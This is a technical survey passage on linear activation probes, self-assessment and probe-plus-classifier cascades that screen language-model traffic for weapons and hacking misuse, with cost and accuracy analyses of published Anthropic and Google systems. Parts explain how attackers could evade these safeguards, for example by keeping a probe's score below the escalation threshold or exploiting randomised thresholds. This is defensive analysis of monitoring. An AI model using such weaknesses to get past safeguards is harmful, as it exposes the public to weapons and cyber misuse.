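Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4. They used probabilities from a fine-tuned text classifier as labels, although plain harmful and harmless labels worked about as well. They trained on about a quarter of their exchanges because using more didn't help.

The test set was about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers had never used any of these participants' exchanges for training. They cut each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens and set each probe's threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the response harmful against a rubric and the probe never flagged it.

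The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and the probe with both did best. Smoothing worked best with a window of around 16 tokens, and worse with much shorter or much longer windows.

The researchers also tried a loss based on the highest probability so far, which suits a streaming monitor because its verdict can't be withdrawn. But with this loss, only the highest-scoring position affects the weight update, which can make training difficult. They also tried starting with the ordinary probabilities and gradually shifting to the running maximum. Neither approach worked as well as smoothing with weighting.

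The default probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector and learns a weight for each number in it. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the model because they wanted to store activations and reuse them while trying out different designs, and each added layer takes more storage.

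The ranking of these variants is fairly convincing because every probe faced the same attacks at the same refusal rate. The 1.4% is harder to interpret. It comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't estimate how often someone could succeed by retrying against this probe. An attack also counts as blocked if the probe flags it at any point, even after some harmful text has appeared, which the researchers acknowledge may make attacks look less successful than they are.

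A refusal rate of 0.1% on general conversations is also a poor guide to the rate on technical ones. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a study with co-authors at Anthropic, argue that the weighted loss causes false alarms on harmless scientific text. The loss concentrates on the highest-scoring passages, so a probe can learn to react to a few technical terms. The researchers replaced the weighting with the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that no single window determines the result. They also penalized variance in the window scores of harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated peaks.

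On chemical-weapons data, these changes improved the version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. It rose from 78.9% to 81.7% on Llama 3.1, from 73.5% to 76.2% on Qwen3 and from 76.4% to 78.1% on Gemma 2. The gain on Llama was about as large as the variation between training runs. Applying the variance penalty to harmful exchanges as well generally reduced the benefit, probably because real misuse can be spread out, with a request in one place and further details in another.

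Averaging the eight highest windows offers little extra protection against the isolated spikes it is meant to suppress. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. A single extreme token raises all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount, and the eight highest could easily be among them. The improvement may therefore have another cause, such as a loss that is easier to optimize.

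A probe can read what a layer's attention step or small network adds to the residual stream, instead of reading the residual stream itself. He and colleagues found that on chemical data, probes reading the small network's output beat those reading the residual stream by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 percentage points in the three models. On biological data the differences were smaller, and attention outputs worked best in two of the three models.

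### Scoring the prompt once or the response as it grows

A probe that scores only the prompt can process the whole request before the model writes anything, so if it flags the request, the user sees no harmful text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose this approach partly because prompts account for the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. But such a probe can't use evidence from the response. When an attacker hides a question in pieces of code, for example, the clearest evidence may appear only once the model starts putting the pieces together.

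Streaming detection scores the response as the model generates it. Under the usual rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies to all the streaming monitors it compares, the whole response is marked unsafe if the score crosses the threshold at any point. The system can then stop the response, but it can't remove what the user has already read. A developer who wants to keep users from reading unsafe text has to hold back some text until the probe has scored it.

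The score at each token can depend only on text that already exists, which is no obstacle for a linear probe. The system also has to update the score cheaply. A moving average needs only its previous value. An attention probe seems to need every earlier token, because each new one changes all the weights, but Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. If A is the score so far and Z is the sum of exp(s) so far, the update for a new token is:

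Z_new = Z + exp(s)

A_new = A + (exp(s) / Z_new) × (v − A)

In the ransomware example, A is 1.64 and Z is 13.1 after the fifth token. The sixth token has s = 2 and v = 3, so Z rises to 20.5 and A to 2.13, the same result the full formula gives for six tokens. The probe can then discard the activation, so memory use stays constant however long the response becomes.

Smoothing delays detection slightly. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when harmful text begins, a 16-token average becomes positive at the ninth harmful token. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 becomes positive at the second but protects less against spikes. Probes add less delay than text classifiers because the system can compute their scores while it generates the response. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a separate classifier adds at least the time it takes to run once.

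Long responses are more likely to cause false alarms because the threshold applies at every token. If each stretch of 16 tokens had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a 1,600-token response would have about a 1% chance. The real increase is slower because neighbouring scores aren't independent, but a developer still has to set the threshold on complete responses using the same stopping rule.

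Weighting the loss isn't the only way to get a streaming monitor. Some systems, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, learn from labels for individual tokens, which are more expensive to collect. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) takes a detector trained on complete texts and reruns it on longer and longer beginnings of the response, with a threshold that the operator can tighten as the final answer approaches. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a small recurrent network that reads the activations in order and gives each token a risk q between 0 and 1. They combine these into a total that can never fall:

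Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

Training compares only the final total with the label of the whole response, so the network can keep the risk low until harmful material appears. But small risks accumulate, and a risk of 0.1% at every token would bring the total to 63% after 1,000 tokens, above the 50% threshold that Garg and colleagues use. On one of their two datasets, both their detector and Kelp, an earlier streaming monitor, made most of their false alarms on the longest fifth of responses.

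A detector can flag a harmful response early. For the model InternLM3 on the other dataset, Garg and colleagues' detector caught 87% of harmful responses, typically 17% of the way through. Kelp caught only 82% but typically flagged them earlier, 11% of the way through. The harmful content doesn't necessarily start at the flag, because neither the labels nor the training objective identifies its first token. The detector may be reacting to an earlier sign, such as the model agreeing to help.

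## Accuracy and cost against separate classifiers

In published comparisons, the best probes are about as accurate as small or medium-sized text classifiers and need a tiny fraction of the computation. Larger text classifiers are usually more accurate, though sometimes by less than the tests can reliably measure. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples has an advantage over a language model that is only prompted to classify, but fine-tuning the language model on the same examples may remove that advantage.

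### Fine-tuned classifiers of four sizes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They monitored the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models and fine-tuned four smaller members as text classifiers, which cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. They trained the probes and classifiers on the same prompts, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

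The harmful test prompts all sought information about biological weapons. About 4,000 were synthetic, some disguised in ways that the training data didn't include. Another 2,500 came from people who had attacked Claude 3.5 models and got harmful answers. The harmless prompts included many that merely looked harmful, so false positive rates were probably higher than in ordinary use.

The moving-average probe and the probe that reads an appended question both scored between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The mean probe scored below the 0.6% classifier. Changing the aggregation rule therefore affected the score more than tripling the text classifier's cost did.

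The researchers also tried a detector partway between a probe and a text classifier. They trained a copy of the monitored model's last layer to answer "harmful" or "not" after an appended question, and kept the original layer for ordinary responses. The detector reuses the computation from all the earlier layers, so it adds little more than one layer's worth. It matched or slightly beat a classifier that uses a quarter as much computation as the monitored model. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve the results further.

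On validation data, the detectors with retrained layers had noticeably higher loss than fully fine-tuned classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the larger model's representations generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a developer who compared detectors only on data like the training data would underrate those that reuse a large model.

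The study may overstate how well the probes perform relative to separate classifiers, for two reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the small classifiers could have improved with longer training. The human attackers also did not know about the probes and were trying to get past other classifiers, and the researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse against people who attack them directly.

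### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with prompted and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The task was to detect high-stakes conversations, many of which have nothing to do with misuse. They trained the probes and fine-tuned classifiers on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

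The probes had a higher AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models, the prompted Llama 8B, and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 12B, but a lower one than the fine-tuned Llama 8B and the largest prompted models. At a 1% false positive rate, the prompted Llama 8B also outperformed the probes, and the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the text classifiers could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

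The labels may have favoured the prompted classifiers. GPT-4o rated each test conversation, and the researchers discarded those with ambiguous ratings. Another large language model with a similar prompt might make some of the same judgements, including the same mistakes. The researchers did check some of the labels by hand and found high agreement.

### Prompted Gemini models

Kramár and colleagues monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with hacking. They compared probes with three Gemini models that judged the text from a fixed prompt. The selected probe in the table is an attention probe they adapted for long inputs. The last column is an average over nine test sets that gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary requests.

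| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
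| Mean linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Flash and flagged half as many harmless security requests. But it flagged more than twice as many ordinary coding requests and missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks.

In the paper's February 2026 version, the results section claims that a variant of the selected probe "outperforms all LLMs". That variant's weighted error is 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's. The reported errors support the introduction's weaker claim that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite.

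The results from Kramár and colleagues don't show that Flash is really better than the selected probe. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the order. Their significance tests compare probes only with other probes. They also chose the probe after seeing test results for several designs, which could make its error look slightly lower than it would be on new data.

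None of the Gemini classifiers was trained for this task. The researchers tried eight other prompts without a significant improvement, but they didn't fine-tune a text classifier on the probes' training data. Their result shows that a well-designed probe can compete with a capable model that is only prompted, but a fine-tuned Flash might do considerably better.

### A result on public benchmarks

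Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million weights that reads the last token's activation at the final layer. They report F1, which combines recall (the detection rate) with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

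The probe's F1 was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded prompts from WildJailbreak and none of its jailbreaks, so the 99.1% shows only that the probe can separate openly harmful requests from ordinary ones.

On AEGIS 2.0, the probe had a higher F1 score than the text classifiers Llama Guard 3 (77.3%) and WildGuard (81.9%). On BeaverTails, it scored lower than WildGuard (84.4%) and BeaverDam (89.9%). Khatri and colleagues took the text classifiers' scores from other papers but trained their probe on examples from each benchmark. A classifier trained on a dataset's own labels usually does better on that dataset than one trained on other data. Khatri and colleagues also describe the larger classifiers as more than 1,000 times the probe's size, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters is only about 560 times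 as large.

F1 also depends on how common harmful inputs are. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 81.4%, which implies a false positive rate of about 13% if half of the test inputs were harmful. At those rates, in a million requests of which 100 were harmful, the probe would catch about 81 harmful requests and flag about 135,000 harmless ones. The results are evidence that the final layer contains a useful signal, but only weak evidence of how the probe would perform in a real service.

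### The cost per token

A language model uses each of its parameters about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations for every token it reads, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

A linear probe also needs two operations per weight, but it has only one weight for each number it reads. Suppose the monitored model has 46 layers and its activations contain 4,096 numbers each. A probe that reads every layer then needs:

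2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A standard transformer has roughly 12d² weights per layer, where d is the length of an activation, so a model with these dimensions has about 9.3 billion weights. Some designs use only part of their weights for each token, which would lower the figures for both the classifier and the monitored model.

| Component | Weights | Operations per token | Share of the monitored model's work |
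|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.00004% |
| Linear probe on all 46 layers | 188,416 | about 377,000 | 0.002% |
| Text classifier | 4 billion | about 8 billion | 43% |
| Monitored model | 9.3 billion | about 18.5 billion | 100% |

The text classifier needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the all-layer probe and nearly a million times as much as the single-layer one. This difference between probes helps explain why published reductions in computation vary so much. McKenzie and colleagues report a reduction of six orders of magnitude with a probe that computes two weighted sums per token on one layer. Kramár and colleagues, who first pass each activation through a small neural network, claim a reduction of more than 10,000 times.

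A probe that reads all L layers of a model, with activations of length d, has L × d weights. The model has about 12 × L × d² weights, so running the probe takes about 1/(12d) as much compute as running the model, regardless of the number of layers. This fraction shrinks as models grow, because larger models have longer activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume a much higher figure of 0.1% for their probes, but only as an illustration, because Anthropic keeps the real dimensions confidential.

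Even a relatively large probe takes little compute. The one that Khatri and colleagues built runs once per prompt and needs about 25 million operations, while a text classifier with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 trillion for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues measured a running time of less than a millisecond for the probe, while the monitored model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its response.

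Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a small text classifier can check the prompt in parallel with the monitored model, without delaying the first token of the response. Some of their own detectors use an appended question, which does add a delay.

### What "almost free" leaves out

These figures include only the compute used to calculate a score. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a company using someone else's model usually lacks.

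Even the model's owner needs serving software that can read activations during generation, pass them to the probe and act on the score. An all-layer probe reads 188,416 numbers per token, or about 377 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Training usually involves storing these numbers, and one input of a million tokens would take up about 377 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues read only one layer, but their long training inputs still didn't fit in their processors' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

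A probe can also be relied on only with the model it was trained on, unless tests show that it transfers to another. Its weights apply to particular positions in the activations, and another model may use those positions differently. Khatri and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show whether a probe transfers. Fitting a new linear probe takes little compute. If 70,000 training prompts averaged 500 tokens, the new model would have to process 35 million tokens, which is little for a large service. Testing the probe takes more work, because the developer has to set a new threshold, measure false positives on real traffic and look for new weaknesses. A text classifier that reads only prompts gives the same scores whichever model it protects.

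Labelled examples are another expense. For the hacking probes, cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the hard negatives. A prompted classifier needs labelled examples only for testing, and the developer can change its policy by editing the prompt. When the policy changes, a probe needs new labels and new training, as does a fine-tuned text classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it. With more examples, the probe had a higher AUROC than the prompted Llama 70B. Llama had seen no examples from that setting, so the result is stronger evidence that relevant labels help than that probes are better than text classifiers.

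### Self-assessment

A monitored model can also judge its own conversations in words. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the assessment.

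This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens in the KV cache. Claude only has to process the instruction and write a short answer. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report about the system, puts the added computation at less than 2%, measured on real traffic. That is far below the 25% that some separate classifiers add, but about 1,000 times the share calculated above for an all-layer probe.

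At a 1% false positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement between the two systems, so they exclude misuse that both missed. Some apparent false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. The 1% rate is ten times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed when it compared probes for blocking responses, but it is easier to tolerate here because a flag leads to further review and doesn't interrupt the user.

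More capable models are better at self-assessment. According to 凤凰网, detection rates in a test of four model sizes ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate. Anthropic also left examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, and detection of the missing category barely fell. Harm probes can be much more sensitive to such gaps, as Latent Guard was with sexual content. But the two systems were given different data, so these results don't show how large the difference is.

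Unlike a probe, self-assessment requires training the monitored model further. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argued against such training because it could have side effects. 凤凰网 describes two stages of training for self-assessment. Claude first learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude wasn't learning to imitate the harmful request or the response. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct formatting, for correctly judging harm, its category and subcategory, and whether Claude had refused, and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

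The assessment also comes too late to stop the response it judges, whereas a streaming probe can stop a response while the model is still generating it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the system as passive monitoring and says Anthropic still relies on other safeguards to block requests in real time.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks, the method reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. An attacker who is blocked learns which message triggered the block and can try another version. Flags recorded in the background don't give attackers this feedback, but the model still writes its assessment with the attacker's text in its context, so a prompt that misleads the model about the request may also mislead it about the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that the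 system can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade it, according to Business Today.

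## Probes as the first stage of a two-stage system

A developer can combine a probe with a text classifier, which is more accurate but takes more compute. In a cascade, the probe scores every exchange and the system passes only some of them to the text classifier. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to an object detector from 2001, which used little computation in its first layer to reject most negative examples and saved the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

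### Why escalation tolerates false positives

When a probe works alone, each false positive means the system refuses a harmless request, so the developer has to set a high threshold and accept more misses. If the system instead sends flagged requests to a second classifier, a false positive only triggers one run of that classifier, which the user may not notice. The developer can therefore lower the threshold until the probe catches nearly all known attacks.

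Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and screens them with a probe. At a strict threshold, the probe flags 70 of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 1,000. At a looser threshold, it flags 95 harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000, which is far too many to refuse. Suppose a text classifier then checks the exchanges flagged at the looser threshold, and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The combined system stops about 90 harmful exchanges and refuses about 500 harmless ones, so it catches more misuse than the strict probe alone and refuses half as many harmless exchanges.

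In general:

detection rate = D₁ × D₂

false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

D₁ and F₁ are the shares of harmful and harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. D₂ and F₂ are the second stage's detection rate and false positive rate on escalated exchanges only. c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once. e is the share of all traffic that the system escalates.

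A developer can't measure F₂ on ordinary traffic, because the harmless exchanges that a probe escalates are mostly hard negatives. A text classifier that flags 0.1% of all traffic might flag 1% or 2% of these exchanges. But if the second stage makes the final decision, the cascade can't refuse more harmless exchanges than the second stage would if it checked all traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe almost matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping recorded attacks, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. If the probe alone decided which requests to refuse, chemists and biologists would get many of the extra refusals. In a cascade, the second classifier can clear the benign requests that the probe flags.

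The cost formula shows why a probe makes a good first stage. The first cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built had text classifiers at both stages. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and the system escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's cost set to 1, the total is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so most of the computation went to screening traffic that was nearly all harmless. A linear probe reduces c₁ almost to zero, so the computation for the whole system becomes roughly the escalation rate times the computation for the second classifier.

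### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, clear the request;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, defer to a prompted language model and use its verdict;
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the request.

The probe classifies requests with extreme scores, and the language model classifies those in between. Six invented requests illustrate how this can outperform either component alone. The probe alone uses a threshold of 0, and the cascade defers to the language model when the probe's logit is between −2 and 1.

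| Probe's logit | True label | Probe alone | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | harmless | clear | clear | clear |
| −4 | harmless | clear | flag (wrong) | clear |
| −1 | harmful | clear (wrong) | flag | defer, then flag |
| 0.5 | harmless | flag (wrong) | clear | defer, then clear |
| 2 | harmful | flag | clear (wrong) | flag |
| 5 | harmful | flag | flag | flag |

The probe and the language model each make two mistakes, while the cascade makes none and runs the language model on only two of the six requests. The example is idealised, because in practice the probe and the language model will sometimes make the same mistake. But it shows that deferring more requests isn't always safer. If the system also deferred the requests at −4 and 2, it would make the language model's errors.

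To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that defers every request to the language model, then work inwards from the two ends of the score range. At each step they let the probe either clear more of the lowest-scoring requests or flag more of the highest-scoring ones, whichever adds the least error per language-model call saved. In the table, letting the probe decide the two lowest-scoring requests removes one mistake, and letting it decide the two highest-scoring ones removes the other. Letting it decide the request at −1 would add a mistake.

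A developer with a fixed budget could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, one cheaper and one more accurate. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could help attackers, who could repeat a request until the system happened to use the less accurate pair. The policy with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

In the researchers' tests on hacking requests, a cascade that deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the selected probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Deferring a random 8% would give an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, barely below the probe's. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from deferring the cases in which the probe is uncertain. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost.

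The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, because the wide error bars overlap here too. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to pick the best point on each cost curve, which could slightly overstate the cascade's accuracy. The paper gives two deferral rates for the same operating point, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The cost saving is much more certain, because at either rate the system avoids more than 90% of calls to the language model.

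Cascades that deferred to Flash did better at every level of cost than those that deferred to the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

### Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's cascade has a single escalation threshold, and the probe never refuses anything by itself. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates its response, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

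z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system stops a response when the final logit is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the response continues. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the final logit is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system stops the response. The classifier alone would have allowed the second response, so the probe still affects the decision after escalation.

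Google's rule discards the probe's score once a case goes to the language model. One practical reason is that Google's prompted model returns only a verdict, whereas a fine-tuned classifier returns a logit that the system can average with the probe's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that this average stopped more recorded attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone, because the two make partly different errors. Equal weights were close to the best, so the slightly higher weight on the probe in the production formula probably matters little.

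From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges as the complete system flagged.

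The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, although Anthropic's post announcing the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the 500 flags may be correct, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system flagged by mistake. It is probably close to the true share if real attempts to build such weapons are rare.

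### Compute and refusals in four systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system with three earlier ones. They measure compute use relative to their older pair of input and output classifiers, which they set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
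| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe uses by far the least compute, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in it than in the other systems. However, it refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade of two text classifiers. According to an appendix, the refusal rates were measured in the first week after each system's deployment, but according to the main text, the 0.05% rate comes from the month in shadow. Small differences between the rates may therefore reflect different periods or users.

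Anthropic's announcement also mentions an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers in 2025. Relative to the newer implementation of the same design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

The published cost figures look inconsistent because each uses a different baseline:

- The system is about 40 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, because 150 / 3.5 ≈ 43.
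- It is about 8 times cheaper than the cascade of two text classifiers, because 27.8 / 3.5 ≈ 8.
- It costs 3.5% as much as the older pair of classifiers.
- It adds roughly 1% to the total cost of running the model.

Anthropic gives the last figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4 and doesn't show the calculation. But it also says in the announcement that the original classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.83%. This only approximately matches Anthropic's figure, since the 23.7% comes from the 2025 system and the 3.5% from a comparison with its later implementation. The percentage also depends on the monitored model. The same classifier work would add about 4% or 5% on a model that cost a fifth as much to run.

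The 43-fold saving in compute comes partly from the probe and partly from a newer, better optimised text classifier. If the probe uses almost no compute and the system sends 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, then running that classifier on all traffic would use 3.5 / 0.055, or about 64 on the table's scale. The same value reproduces the figure for the other cascade, since 64 × 0.43 ≈ 27.5. Replacing the old exchange classifier with the newer one therefore reduced compute from 150 to about 64, a factor of 2.3, and screening with the probe reduced it by a further factor of 18. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put the first factor at 3, so this breakdown is only rough.

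In an experiment on recorded exchanges about weapons, the cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku-based classifier alone while using one-hundredth of the compute. A saving that large would require an escalation rate of only about 1%. At the 5.5% rate on real traffic, the equivalent saving is 18-fold.

The paper's abstract also has two versions, which give different figures. The version on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations gives a 5.4-fold saving (150 / 27.8) and a refusal rate of 0.036%. Those figures belong to the cascade of two text classifiers, without a probe. The version in the conference proceedings gives the figures for the system with the probe, a 40-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

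### What the first stage clears

The second classifier never receives an exchange that the probe has cleared, so it can't correct the probe's misses. The detection rate D₁ × D₂ can't exceed D₁, however good the second stage is.

Suppose a system receives 100 harmful exchanges, and its text classifier detects 95% of those the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 99 of them, the system catches about 94, but if it escalates 70, the system catches about 67. In the second case, improving the text classifier's detection rate to 99% would raise the number caught to only about 69, while improving the probe so that it escalates 90 would raise it to about 86.

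A probe's average performance can also hide a much lower D₁ for one type of attack. At a single threshold, Google's selected probe missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. The cascade can catch some of these missed attacks because its lower threshold, τ₁, defers cases that the probe would otherwise have narrowly cleared, but it still misses attacks that score below τ₁. Under Google's rule, the language model also can't correct false positives that score above τ₂, because it never receives them.

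Developers choose the escalation threshold using known attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold for their cascade of two text classifiers so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack datasets. A new type of attack might score lower. An attacker who can keep the probe's score below the threshold doesn't have to fool the second classifier. Scoring the exchange throughout the response makes this harder, because the score has to stay low until the end.

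A lower threshold guards against missed misuse and takes fairly little extra compute. If Anthropic's system escalated 20% of traffic instead of 5.5%, its relative compute would rise from 3.5 to about 13, still less than half that of the cascade of two text classifiers. By the 23.7% figure, the whole system would then add about 3% to the compute needed to run the model. However, the second classifier would have to judge nearly four times as many exchanges, and the system would refuse some of the additional harmless ones.

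Misses in the first stage are also hard to measure once the system is deployed. Suppose the probe clears 945,000 exchanges and 10 of them are harmful. If the developer sends a random sample of 10,000 cleared exchanges to the second classifier, the sample has only about a one in ten chance of containing a harmful one. Finding such misses requires deliberate attacks on the system or a separate monitor of all traffic, such as the self-assessment system that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer of protection alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

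Even an accurate cascade can protect only the traffic that the developer sends through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Which deployed models use probes

Google and Anthropic have both confirmed using harm probes on deployed models. Google's probes in Gemini target misuse for hacking, but Kramár and colleagues don't specify which versions of Gemini have them or whether the probes defer cases to a language model. The cascade results are therefore evidence about a design that Google tested, which may not be the one it deployed.

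Anthropic's clearest confirmation that it uses such a system comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who say that theirs guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, the traffic figures they describe in detail come from the shadow deployment. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic rolled out its current, much cheaper filtering system earlier in 2026, which fits the same timeline.

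According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, a probe screens activations across all Claude Opus 5 traffic for hacking misuse, and the system escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more often useful to attackers. If this second-hand report is accurate, Anthropic has extended the two-stage design from weapons to hacking.

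The evidence for Anthropic's most capable models is less specific. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity on Fable, the generally available version. Its summary calls them classifiers, which could mean probes, text classifiers or both. In a post about the biology safeguards for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems". That sounds more like separate models than linear probes, but it doesn't rule out a probe as the first stage. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says only that the cyber safeguards resemble those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

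A two-stage safeguard doesn't necessarily use a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's systems for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. Only content on such a topic goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute.

The low refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't carry over to these newer safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz roughly estimates that Fable 5's safeguards activate on 5% of a typical user's queries, a hundred times the 0.05% from the shadow deployment. His estimate covers biology, hacking and the development of frontier AI models together. Anthropic also deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked queries go to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false positive inconveniences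 the user less than a refusal would.

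## From curated training sets to real user traffic

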